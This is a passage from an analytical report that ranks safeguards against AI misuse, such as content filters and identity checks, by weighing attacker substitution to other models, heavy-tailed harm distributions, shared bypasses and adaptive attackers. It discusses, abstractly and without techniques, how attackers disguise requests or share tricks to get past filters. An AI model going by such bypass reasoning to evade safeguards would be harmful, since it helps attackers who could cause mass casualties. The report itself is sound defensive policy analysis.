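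The 26% is the share of examinations that found some movement, not the share of blocked offenders who moved, so it can't serve as the substitution rate in the formula for risk removed. The Center also warns that researchers may miss offenders who switch to places without data or to crimes that are harder to detect.

Its account of who switches is more useful for AI. Offenders are more likely to switch if they are highly motivated, if they already know how to use the alternative, and if it is close by. Anyone can open a second chatbot in another browser tab, and it works much like the first, so the last two conditions favour switching. Motivation will vary, and a curious novice may give up as a casual shoplifter would, while someone who has spent a year planning an attack probably won't.

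This suggests that skilled attackers may switch more often than novices. But novices' questions are easier for other models to answer, which could make novices switch more often. If no novices switch, the filter ranks above the checks on the average ratio in the severe state only if at least about 95% of blocked skilled attackers switch.

### What would settle substitution for AI

Developers could start by checking what help attackers can get elsewhere. After the report that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. A developer could routinely give other models a sample of the requests its filter blocks and grade the answers separately for novices' and specialists' requests. The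 results would give an upper limit on equal substitution, because some blocked attackers won't look for help elsewhere.

Researchers could measure how much the alternative helps by repeating the laboratory trial of novices and adding a third group that uses the best open-weight model. If 5% succeeded with the internet alone, 15% with the open model and 20% with the frontier model, the open model would provide two thirds of the help that the frontier model does. Safeguards on the frontier model could then remove at most the remaining third. The new trial would need far more than the original 153 people, or a finer measure than completing every core task, to detect such differences.

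A regulator could measure how many attackers switch by introducing identity checks at one company at a time and counting comparable misuse at the others. If serious cases fell by 100 at the first company and rose by 30 elsewhere, about 30% of those 100 cases would have moved. A fall elsewhere would suggest that the benefit had spread. Researchers used a similar design to study a British neighbourhood renewal programme. They examined 383 surrounding zones and found that crime had moved into 2% of them and the benefit had spread to 23%.

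The developer wouldn't need a precise answer, because in the ordinary state the filter is worth its cost as long as fewer than 74% of all blocked attackers switch, and the checks are as long as fewer than 50% do. But company records can't include people who run open-weight models on their own computers, so this design would underestimate how many switch. Police could help fill the gap by recording which AI models they find on the computers of people they arrest for planning attacks, and whether those people had first tried a model with safeguards.

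## How much of the expected harm lies in the worst events

Even with good figures for bypass and substitution, a developer can misrank two safeguards if one stops small attacks but misses the largest. The worked example can't show this because it measures harm in average deaths per year.

### The tail exponent

Harm is heavy-tailed when the chance of an event falls only slowly as its size grows. The usual model is the Pareto distribution, in which

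chance that an event's harm is at least *x* = (*m* ÷ *x*)^α

Here *m* is the size of the smallest event counted, and α is the tail exponent. A lower α means a heavier tail. Doubling the size divides the chance of an event at least that large by four when α is 2, but by only about 2.1 when α is 1.1. The average harm per event is *m* × α ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

The worst fraction *p* of events starts at size *m* × *p*^(−1/α), and the events beyond any given size average α ÷ (α − 1) times that size. Multiplying these together with *p* and dividing by the overall average gives

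share of total harm from the worst fraction *p* of events = *p*^(1 − 1/α)

The worst 1% of events therefore account for 10% of the harm when α is 2, for 22% when α is 1.5, and for 66% when α is 1.1.

Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, and others report 1 ÷ α under the name ξ. For terrorist attacks, a published density exponent of 2.4 means that α is 1.4 and the worst 1% of attacks account for 27% of the harm. Using 2.4 as α would incorrectly give 7%.

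### How the exponent reverses a ranking

Suppose two safeguards cost the same. A routine safeguard prevents 90% of events of every size outside the worst 1%, but none of those within it. An all-round safeguard prevents 40% of events of every size. When α is 2, the routine safeguard removes 81% of the harm and ranks first. When α is 1.1, it removes only 31%, so the all-round safeguard ranks first. They tie at an α of about 1.15, where the worst 1% of events account for 56% of the harm.

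The ranking of the content filter and the identity checks can reverse in the same way. Suppose skilled attackers cause the worst 1% of events and novices cause the rest. The filter costs less per death averted than the identity checks when novices cause more than 29% of the harm, which under this assumption happens when α is above about 1.08.

### What the records show

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) uses a later version of the data, with 13,274 attacks. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, starting with the plague of Athens in 429 BC. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues,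 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It measures deaths per year as a share of the world's population, so its exponent doesn't describe total deaths.

| Source | Events used to fit the tail | α |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset and colleagues | 547 terrorist attacks with at least 12 deaths | 1.38 |
| Clauset and Woodard | 994 terrorist attacks with at least 10 deaths | 1.4 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths | 0.6 |
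| Marani and colleagues | 151 epidemics above a minimum yearly death rate | 0.71 |

The routine safeguard ranks first if harm from AI misuse resembles that of past terrorism, but the all-round safeguard ranks first if it resembles that of past epidemics. Righetti's model of AI-assisted bioterrorism assumes harm resembling that of past epidemics and implies an average of more than a million deaths per epidemic.

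Even within terrorism, the estimate of α depends on which records are used. Clauset and Woodard get 0.93, which is too low for a finite average, for attacks in which attacker and target come from different countries, and 1.91 from another database that defines terrorism more broadly.

Estimates of the exponent α for cyber losses fall on both sides of 1.15. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimates an α of 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per incident. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimates about 1.2 from a small sample of cybercrime complaints. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and finds that losses from some kinds of incident are consistent with an infinite average. Lost records and lost money are different measures of harm,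 so a developer should use the exponent for the one it wants to reduce.

### How few events fix the exponent

The standard error of an estimated α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail. If the true α is 1.4, a developer needs about 120 large events to rule out 1.15 with 95% confidence. The terrorism records contain enough events, but Cirillo and Taleb have only 25 epidemics. Their standard error implies a 95% interval for α from about 0.4 to 1.7, so a developer can't tell from their data which of the two safeguards ranks first.

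Attacks with chemical or biological weapons are the closest match to some kinds of AI misuse, but Clauset and colleagues found only 19. The α for deaths and injuries combined is about 0.5, but one attack, the release of sarin in Tokyo, accounts for 96% of the recorded casualties, and they note that the database's figure for it is too high.

Small samples usually give too low an average because most of them contain none of the largest events. A sample of 50 events has a 61% chance of including none from the worst 1%. If α is 1.1 and the smallest event kills 10 people, the true average is 110 deaths per event, but samples without any of the worst 1% average only 38. If α is 1 or less, the sample average never converges and tends to rise as records get longer, because one new event can kill more people than all earlier events combined.

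The Pareto distribution may also be the wrong model. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a lognormal distribution to the same 72 epidemics. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve and the average is always finite. The lognormal fits the data as well as the Pareto tail does, and among the largest 21 epidemics the two fits are indistinguishable. Corral also found that the estimated α keeps rising as smaller epidemics are left out, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal.

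This dispute affects the ranking less than it seems to. With deaths capped at 8 billion, Corral's lognormal distribution puts about 79% of the expected deaths in the worst 1% of epidemics. With the same cap, a Pareto distribution that starts at 200,000 deaths and has an α of 0.62 puts about 82% there. The all-round safeguard ranks first under both. The parameters of either distribution are a bigger source of doubt than the choice between them.

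### Weitzman's argument

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman used heavy tails to challenge cost-benefit analysis itself. His main example is how much the world will warm in response to greenhouse gases.

Suppose scientists believe that the outcome follows a bell curve but don't know how wide the curve is. They must estimate its width from a limited number of observations, so it could always be much wider than they think. Averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a distribution with a heavy tail. More observations make the tail thinner, but it stays heavy after any finite number of them.

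Weitzman combines this with a standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. For larger disasters, the probability falls like a power of the disaster's size, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of having one more dollar in the future is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

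An analyst can get a finite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. Weitzman derives this minimum from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's collapse. But nobody knows that amount, and the answer grows without limit as the amount rises. Weitzman therefore thinks the infinity is easy to remove but the underlying problem remains, because the result depends on a minimum that nobody understands well.

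For safeguards, expected harm is finite, because the worked example values every death at $10 million however large the disaster, and a death toll can't exceed the world's population. Expected net benefit and the theorems about background risk both rely on finite averages, which wouldn't exist without a limit on total harm if α were 1 or less.

The limit can still decide the ranking. Suppose α is 1, the smallest event kills 10 people, and the analyst limits the number of deaths counted for any one event. The routine safeguard ranks first if the limit is below about 116,000 deaths, and the all-round safeguard ranks first above that. An analyst who thinks an engineered virus could kill at most 50,000 people will therefore disagree about the ranking with one who thinks it could kill millions, even if they agree on α. When α is 1.4, no choice of limit can reverse the order, because a limit only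 reduces the share of harm in the worst events.

### Bounded harm and finite willingness to pay

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objects to Weitzman's assumption about wellbeing, which implies that avoiding zero consumption is worth an unlimited amount. If it were, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small its chance of hitting the Earth. But societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be very expensive. Nordhaus also argues that heavy tails alone don't make the expected loss infinite. The tail has to be heavy enough, or people averse enough to risk, that losses grow faster than their probabilities fall.

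Nordhaus estimated how heavy the tail is in practice from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15%, the tail exponent was about 4.2, too high for the dismal theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. This is weak evidence about global catastrophes, since none happened in those years.

*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) reviews other economists' tests of how much the bounds matter, and the results differ by model. In one model, people would pay 3% to 5% of their consumption to eliminate all climate damage, whether the highest possible warming was 20°C or 50°C. In another, they would pay 10% if consumption could fall to 0.5% of its present level, but 99% if it could fall to a ten-millionth of that level.

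Conte and Kelly add that the amount people should pay need not be infinite to have the same effect on policy. In a leading climate model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of the world's output. If people should pay at least that much, the recommendation is already zero emissions. Similarly, the all-round safeguard ranks first whether the worst 1% of events account for 60% of the harm or 99%.

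A tail can therefore matter a great deal without making the analysis impossible. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less. An analyst who left out those outcomes would badly underestimate the loss, which is still finite when they are included.

### When to buy the safeguard aimed at the worst cases

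Even if the worst events cause most of the harm, a safeguard that targets them may not be the best one for the developer to buy, because it may stop few of them. Suppose a specialist safeguard costs the same as the other two, acts only on the worst 1% of events and prevents 20% of those. When α is 1.1, it removes 13% of all harm, less than half as much as the routine safeguard. It would have to prevent 61% of the worst events to match the all-round safeguard.

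Nordhaus makes the same point about asteroids. If no policy could stop the very worst impacts, they should not affect the choice of policy, however much of the expected harm they account for. For AI misuse, the attackers able to cause the worst events may also be the best at getting past safeguards and the most determined to find another model. The developer needs to know how much a safeguard reduces the harm from those attackers, which the tail exponent doesn't measure.

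The conclusion also fails if large events grow out of small ones. Every epidemic starts with a few infections, and nobody can tell at that stage how many people will die. A safeguard that prevents 90% of deliberate releases, regardless of how they would have developed, prevents 90% of the expected deaths at any α. Most of the releases it prevents would have stayed small, so it can be mistaken for a measure against small incidents. A filter also has no information about how many people an attack would kill, so it will miss the worst events more often than others only if they differ in some way that affects filtering, for example because skilled attackers plan them.

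Even a slight effect on the worst events can change the ranking. When α is 1.1, the routine safeguard ranks first again if it prevents more than 14% of the worst events.

Using a Pareto model, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 46% chance that a decade with 2,000 deadly attacks a year would include one at least as deadly as the attack on New York on September 11, 2001. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance was 12%. They also found that the share of attacks killing at least 10 people stayed at about 8% while the yearly number of attacks rose twentyfold. This is consistent with large and small attacks having common causes, so reducing terrorism in general may reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

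However, the forecasts assume that attacks of every size become rarer in the same proportion, which would not be true of a safeguard that stops only amateurs. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and follow a single distribution.

### Caps, tail averages and thresholds

A developer that can't estimate the tail precisely can report how the safeguards rank on several measures. The table compares the routine and all-round safeguards when α is 1.4 and the smallest event kills 10 people. The figures cover all the events that would happen without a safeguard, and a prevented event counts as zero deaths.

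| Measure | No safeguard | Routine | All-round | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per event | 35 | 12 | 21 | Routine |
| Average, counting at most 1,000 deaths per event | 31 | 8 | 19 | Routine |
| Average of the worst 1% of outcomes | 939 | 939 | 652 | All-round |
| Chance of more than 100 deaths | 4.0% | 1.3% | 2.4% | Routine |
| Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.10% | All-round |

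A cap on harm keeps the estimate finite and prevents any single huge event from dominating it. But a low cap ignores most of a catastrophe's harm. With a cap of a thousand deaths, a million deaths would count the same as a thousand. A cap is easiest to defend when it reflects a physical limit. For data breaches, *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) puts that limit at tens of billions of records. Where no such limit is known, the developer should give the cap at which the ranking reverses, so that readers can judge whether larger events are plausible.

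A tail average suits a regulator whose main duty is to prevent disasters. The routine safeguard scores zero on this measure because it removes no harm from the worst 1%, although it removes more harm overall. The tail average is also hard to estimate because it depends entirely on the rarest events, and it is infinite if α is 1 or less and there is no cap. Cirillo and Taleb avoided an infinite average by capping deaths at the world's population. They estimate that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

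The chance of passing a threshold is finite for any α, and it depends less on the shape of the far tail than average harm does. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 between 1968 and 2007. They got 30% to 35% from Pareto models, 19% from a stretched exponential model and 11% from a lognormal one. These estimates differ by a factor of about three, whereas estimates of average harm could be finite under one model and infinite under another.

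The ranking can depend on where the threshold is set, which is the weakness of using one. In the table, the routine safeguard ranks first for any threshold below about 176 deaths, and the all-round safeguard for any higher one. A regulator should therefore choose the threshold before companies submit their results, or each company can pick the one that favours its own safeguard.

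## Which causal model of misuse to use

The calculations so far assume that a safeguard stops a fixed share of attackers and has no effect on the rest. This is one causal model, or account of how a safeguard prevents harm. A safeguard might instead work mainly by wasting attackers' time, fail for everyone at once when somebody publishes a way around it, or cause attackers to change their plans. Two developers who agree on every test result can still rank the content filter and the identity checks differently if they use different causal models.

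### A chain of steps

Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so they calculate the chance of success by multiplying together one factor for each step. Halving any factor therefore halves the chance of success, and so the harm, whether the step was easy or hard.

This model ranks safeguards highest on the steps where AI helps most, because a safeguard on an AI model can at best return a step's success rate to what it would be without AI. If AI raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% at one step and from 80% to 90% at another, blocking its help with the first removes 80% of the harm, compared with 11% for the second. In the nine cyberattack models of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI helps more with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage than with the other eleven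 kinds of step. The researchers do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Multiplying separately estimated success rates for each step underestimates how many attackers succeed if the same people are good at every step. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all attackers can manage each one. Multiplying gives about 3%, which is correct if the skills are unrelated. But if the same half can manage every step, 50% complete the attack, and a safeguard that stops only the other half prevents no harm because those attackers would have failed anyway.

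### Added time

AISI and several collaborators built a different model for their example safety case, a structured argument that an AI assistant's risk stays below a set level. In this "uplift model", safeguards make an attack take longer, so some attackers give up.

Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, the damage from a success, *D*, and the distribution of the time attackers will invest, *f*(*t*). They also estimate the chance of success after time *t* with no assistant, *N*(*t*), and with an unprotected one, *U*(*t*). An attacker using the unprotected assistant makes *Q* useful requests per unit of time. Testers measure *E*(*r*), the extra time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, *S*, then follows from

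*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)

This means that an attacker makes the same progress as before, but *E*(*r*) later. The yearly harm is

*aD* ∫ *S*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

and the assistant's added risk is this figure minus the harm that attackers would cause with no assistant.

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, a success kills 300 people, and attackers who finish the work have a 10% chance of success. Righetti's estimates of how long attackers persist fit a simple curve in which a share 1/*t* of them are still working after *t* months. Expected deaths per year are then 300/*t*, where *t* is the number of months the attack takes. Suppose also that the filter doubles the time every request takes, and that the identity checks delay an attacker only once, by the month it takes to get a stolen identity.

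| | Months needed | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 25 |
| Unprotected assistant | 3 | 100 |
| Assistant with filter | 6 | 50 |
| Assistant with identity checks | 4 | 75 |

The filter removes twice as much risk as the checks and costs less, so it ranks first. Under this model, safeguards rank higher if they delay attackers repeatedly. If the developer also banned attackers after each month of work, they would need three stolen identities instead of one. The attack would then take six months, and the checks would remove as much risk as the filter.

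The published equation for the harm with no assistant appears to contain a mistake. It uses *U*, the success curve for the unprotected assistant, although the list of inputs defines a separate curve, *N*, that no equation uses. With *U*, the added risk of the assistant with the filter would be 50 − 100, or minus 50 deaths. With *N*, it is 50 − 25, or 25 deaths. Because safeguards can only slow attackers down, the printed equation would make every safeguarded assistant seem to reduce harm or leave it unchanged. The mistake would not change the ranking of two safeguards, since it shifts both results by the same amount, but it could make a dangerous assistant look fit for release.

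The model also assumes that an attempt takes at least two weeks, that attempts are independent and evenly spread over the year, and that attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day. Its designers accept that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative.

The model assumes that attackers keep sending the assistant the same requests however slow it becomes. Under that assumption, if the filter made the work six times slower, the attack would take 18 months and cause about 17 expected deaths, fewer than the 25 expected with no assistant. Real attackers would stop using the assistant long before it became that slow, so no safeguard on it could prevent more than 75 of the 100 expected deaths.

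Using an average delay can also overstate a safeguard's effect. If half the attackers got past the filter immediately and the other half needed six extra months, the average delay would still be three months, but expected deaths would be 67 instead of 50.

### A shared bypass

If everyone can use a trick that one person finds, the average attacker's skill or patience matters much less. Suppose such tricks disable the filter half the time in the worked example's ordinary state. The filter then averts 38 deaths a year instead of 76, at $5.26 million per death averted. The checks still avert 60 at $5 million each, so they rank first, provided no similar trick defeats them.

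Safeguards rank higher in the model if they fail for one attacker at a time. But if faster repairs cut the filter's downtime from half the year to a tenth, the filter would avert 68 deaths and rank first again.

AISI and its collaborators simulated a shared bypass by making their safeguards fail suddenly while a model was in use. Risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work, so a developer that repaired the fault or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. But the simulation assumes that news of the bypass attracts no additional attackers, and a month would be far too slow if attackers could cause great harm within a few days.

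### Adversaries who adapt

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. Intelligence experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, and a computer model combined them with estimates of the consequences. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The council objected that terrorists watch what defenders do and adjust, so the probability that they choose a given attack "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It proposed three ways to calculate that probability, including a model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds and the defender then deals with the attack. It also reported mathematical errors and needless complexity, and advised against basing decisions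 on the assessment until DHS corrected it.

In a technical review of the Council's draft, DHS (2008) answered that its experts had already considered the terrorists' goals and intelligence when they gave their probabilities. It found only one real error, which had not affected the results. It also argued that assuming terrorists always choose the most harmful attack amounts to planning for the worst case, because terrorists can't predict consequences that the government struggles to predict. A simpler analysis that DHS had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities, but this is limited reassurance because DHS carried out both analyses.

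The dispute continued in a journal. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of expert probabilities. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. Brown, who had served on the Council's committee, and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that a risk estimate can change what attackers do. Attackers may avoid the attack the defender ranks as most likely, so that it never happens. If they are unsure what would work, they may instead copy the defender's view, which makes the estimate come true.

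Their main example doesn't depend on leaked estimates. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance, and chooses whichever looks more likely to succeed. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000. Brown and Cox calculate the middle row of the table, and the other rows follow from the same figures.

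| What the attacker can find out first | Expected lives saved by protecting B heavily | By protecting both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The best defence changes even though the odds the defender knows stay the same. When defenders can't tell what attackers will learn, Brown and Cox recommend the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This approach closely resembles the rules for choosing across scenarios.

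DHS's objection has some force against this example, because few terrorists could find out in advance whether a biological attack would succeed. But an attacker can test a content filter by sending it requests, which may take very little effort. Identity checks are harder to test if every failure uses up a stolen identity. Under the adaptive model, it is therefore better to use safeguards that are hard to test, and to protect the routes an attacker could take roughly evenly. Those routes include other companies' models, since *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between companies.

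Novices' adaptation to the filter could reverse the ranking in the ordinary state. If about 64% of novices learned to disguise requests as well as skilled attackers do, the average novice's chance of getting past the filter would reach 55%, and the checks would match the filter on cost per death averted.

### Averaging the models

A developer that can't tell which causal model is right could average their answers. The standard method is Bayesian model averaging. Each model starts with a weight, and the data change it:

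new weight = (old weight × probability the model gave to the data) ÷ (sum of this product over all the models)

The developer multiplies each model's prediction by its new weight and adds the results.

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) explains that Bayesian model averaging suits cases in which one of the listed models is true. If none is, the method puts nearly all the weight on the model closest to the truth as data accumulate, even if that model is badly wrong. The weights also depend on details that hardly affect the estimates. Making a vague prior for one quantity ten times as wide can divide the model's weight by about ten while leaving the estimate almost unchanged.

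Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead. In stacking, the analyst leaves out one observation at a time, uses each model to predict it from the remaining observations, and chooses the model weights that make the combined predictions score best. The weights don't represent the probability that a model is true, so stacking doesn't require any of the models to be true.

Bayesian averaging and stacking can rank the filter and the checks differently. Suppose that ten novices try to get past the filter every month for five years, and that all ten succeed in 12 of the 60 months. If each novice had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all ten succeeding in a given month would be one in 10 billion. Bayesian averaging therefore puts almost all the weight on the other model, in which a shared bypass disables the filter half the time. Under that model, the filter averts 38 deaths and ranks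 second. But the filter failed in only a fifth of the months. Stacking matches that rate by giving the shared-bypass model a weight of 40%, and the filter then averts 61 deaths and ranks first.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends using stacking to weight statistical models written by a language model, because there is no reason to expect the true model to be among them. The same is true of the causal models of misuse. But stacking requires outcome data, which don't exist for AI-assisted catastrophes. A developer can use stacking on bypass records, but the weights for a whole causal model will come mostly from judgement.

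### Experience in health economics

*Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) compares two operations for a swollen aorta. In the original model, the newer operation had a 1.1% chance of being cost-effective at £20,000 per year of healthy life. Changing any one of three uncertain assumptions about death rates raised that chance to at most 8.1%, but changing all three raised it to 52%.

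Jackson and colleagues argue for weighting such models by how well they should predict new data, since the processes behind disease are too complex for any of the listed models to be true. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* (Jackson, Sharples and Thompson, 2010) uses the same predictive weighting for implanted heart defibrillators. In the aorta study, however, Jackson and colleagues left an important choice out of the average, namely which rate of death to assume soon after the older operation. The rate was 5% in the trial and 8% in hospital records, and fit to the data can't show which figure better represents future patients. Choosing between causal models of misuse often involves this kind of judgement.

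Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley proposed in 2014 that analysts work with one model rather than list rival ones. The analyst adds error terms to the parts that might be wrong, then estimates how much improving each part would be worth.

### Whether an average informs or conceals

The case for averaging is that the developer has to install some safeguard, and choosing one model gives all the others a weight of zero. Averaging also shows how much a disagreement over the models affects the ranking. In the ordinary state, the filter stays first on cost per death averted unless the shared-bypass model gets more than 95% of the weight, and first on net benefit unless that model gets more than 68%.

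For the colleague who puts the chance of the severe state at 3%, it takes less doubt about the filter to change the ranking. If a shared bypass would halve the filter's effect in both states, a 35% weight on the model with that bypass is enough to give the checks the higher expected net benefit. The developer, at 30%, already prefers the checks. If the colleague doubted enough that the filter would hold, the two could agree on the checks without settling their dispute about the severe state.

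An average can also obscure which assumptions produced a result. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) evaluates a $250 billion programme to bring the world's health systems up to international standards for a century. It assumes that the programme would cut the risk of human extinction from biological weapons by 1%, and estimates that risk in three ways.

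| Source of the risk estimate | Cost per year of life saved, counting all future generations | With future years discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous viruses | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Extrapolation from the sizes of past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

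The programme is cheap under every model when future generations count in full, even though the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 13,000. With discounting, whether it is worth buying depends on the model. Health services in rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 per year of healthy life reasonable, and only the survey's estimate is below that.

Averaging the three models would mostly reflect the survey, whose estimate of deaths is by far the highest. With the lowest cost from each model and future generations counted in full, equal weights give a cost of 37 cents per year of life, and 99% of the benefit comes from the survey. With discounting, a 1% weight on the survey is enough for the programme to pass the $100,000 test. With the highest cost from each model, the survey needs a weight of about 49%. Yet Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the survey's answers as probably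 very subjective and unreliable.

An average can also hide a better option. If the filter averts 76 deaths under one model and 38 under the other, a developer that sees only the average of 57 might reject the filter without considering faster repairs, which are the remedy under the shared-bypass model. The developer should therefore publish each model's result beside the average, and the model weight at which the ranking reverses.

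### Telling the models apart

If the developer were sure of the ordinary state and considered separate and shared bypasses equally likely, finding out which model was correct would be worth $60 million a year.

Records of when attacks succeed would be the most helpful evidence on whether attackers share bypasses. If they do, successes should come in bursts, with unconnected accounts using the same technique. If we start with an even chance that a shared bypass disables the filter in half of all months, five months without a burst would reduce that chance to 3%, because each one halves the odds. Five such months would be much weaker evidence against a bypass that disables the filter in one month in ten, since they would still occur 59% of the time.

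To find out whether a filter blocks attackers or only delays them, the developer could give testers much more time. If most of those who fail in the first 20 hours succeed by 200, the filter mainly delays attackers, and its value depends on how long real attackers persist. Logs of how long blocked users keep trying would give some evidence of that. The developer could also have the same testers attempt every step of an attack. If the same people keep succeeding, the analyst shouldn't multiply the steps' average success rates as though the steps were independent.

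Adaptation is easier to detect if the developer changes a safeguard and announces the change only later. Attackers who switch methods only after being blocked are learning from experience, while those who switch on the day of the announcement are reading what the developer publishes. Minor misuse such as fraud is common enough to provide data on this. But a fraudster can move to an easier target and lose little, while someone set on causing an epidemic may have only one plan, so a model that fits fraudsters may not fit the people it is most important to stop.

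## Whether uncertainties common to all safeguards cancel out

When an analyst compares safeguards against AI misuse, errors in some inputs cancel out because they distort every safeguard's estimate in the same way. Errors in other inputs don't, and the analyst can find out which inputs are which. An analyst who can't say how much harm misuse will cause may still claim to know which safeguard reduces it more cheaply, but this assumes that a mistake about the size of the threat is the kind that cancels out.

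### Factors that multiply both effects

Let *K* be the expected deaths a year without a safeguard, and let *f* and *g* be the shares of those deaths that the content filter and the identity checks prevent. The filter costs less per death averted when

$200M ÷ (*K* × *f*) < $300M ÷ (*K* × *g*)

Multiplying both sides by *K* removes it from the inequality, so any factor that only scales *K*, such as the total number of attempts or the deaths per success, does not affect the ranking. The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel in the same way in the uplift model.

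In the ordinary state's mix of attackers, *f* is 0.76 and *g* is 0.6.

| Total expected deaths a year | Filter, cost per death averted | Identity checks, cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $26M | $50M |
| 100 | $2.6M | $5M |
| 1,000 | $0.26M | $0.5M |

The checks cost 1.9 times as much per death averted in every row.

Some very large uncertainties cancel out this way. Righetti's evidence on how many people would attempt a biological attack gave rates that differ by a factor of five million. If the error is the same for novices and skilled attackers, it can't change which safeguard is more cost-effective.

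### The covariance of two estimates

For differences, the result depends on how closely the two estimates move together:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var *X* + Var *Y* − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

Suppose a developer estimates that one safeguard averts 150 deaths a year and another averts 120, each with a standard deviation of 40. If the correlation between the estimates is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 1,600 + 1,600 − 2 × 0.9 × 40 × 40, or 320, and its standard deviation is about 18. If the estimates were independent, the standard deviation would be about 57. Assuming normal distributions, the probability that the first safeguard averts more deaths is about 95% if the estimates are correlated and 70% if they are independent.

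Separate error bars don't show how much uncertainty the two safeguards share. The 95% intervals are 72 to 228 deaths for the first safeguard and 42 to 198 for the second, whatever the correlation. A reader who sees how much the intervals overlap will probably conclude that nobody can tell which safeguard is better. The textbook chapter *Comparing System Configurations* explains that finding out which of two systems is better requires only the difference between them. The developer should therefore publish an interval for the difference, which is −5 to 65 deaths with the correlation and −81 to 141 without it.

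Even when two safeguards share a factor perfectly, the size of the difference between them is uncertain. If *K* averages 100 with a standard deviation of 50, the filter averts 76 deaths on average with a standard deviation of 38, and the checks avert 60 with a standard deviation of 30. The difference averages 16 with a standard deviation of 8, so its standard deviation is also half its mean. But the difference is always 16% of *K*, so it can't be negative.

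### Drawing shared inputs once

A simulation preserves the correlation only if it draws each shared input once per run and uses that value for both safeguards. Suppose *K* has a lognormal distribution with a 90% chance of lying between 10 and 1,000. If each run draws *K* once, the filter has the lower cost per death averted in every run. If each run draws *K* separately for each safeguard, the filter has the lower cost in only about 63% of runs, because many runs compare the filter under a small threat with the checks under a large one.

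Separate draws can also make useless research look valuable. Suppose *K* is equally likely to be 50 or 150, and a death averted is worth $10 million. The filter has the higher net benefit either way, so learning *K* can't improve the choice between the two safeguards. With separate draws, though, the checks have the higher net benefit in a quarter of runs, by $420 million, so learning *K* appears to be worth $105 million a year.

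Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, study simulating two systems with the same random numbers to save computing time. In a simulated queue, the random arrivals are only noise, so separate draws would also give the right average difference after enough runs. An analyst comparing safeguards has a stronger reason to use common draws, because the size of the threat is a single unknown fact and more runs with separate draws will not correct the 63%.

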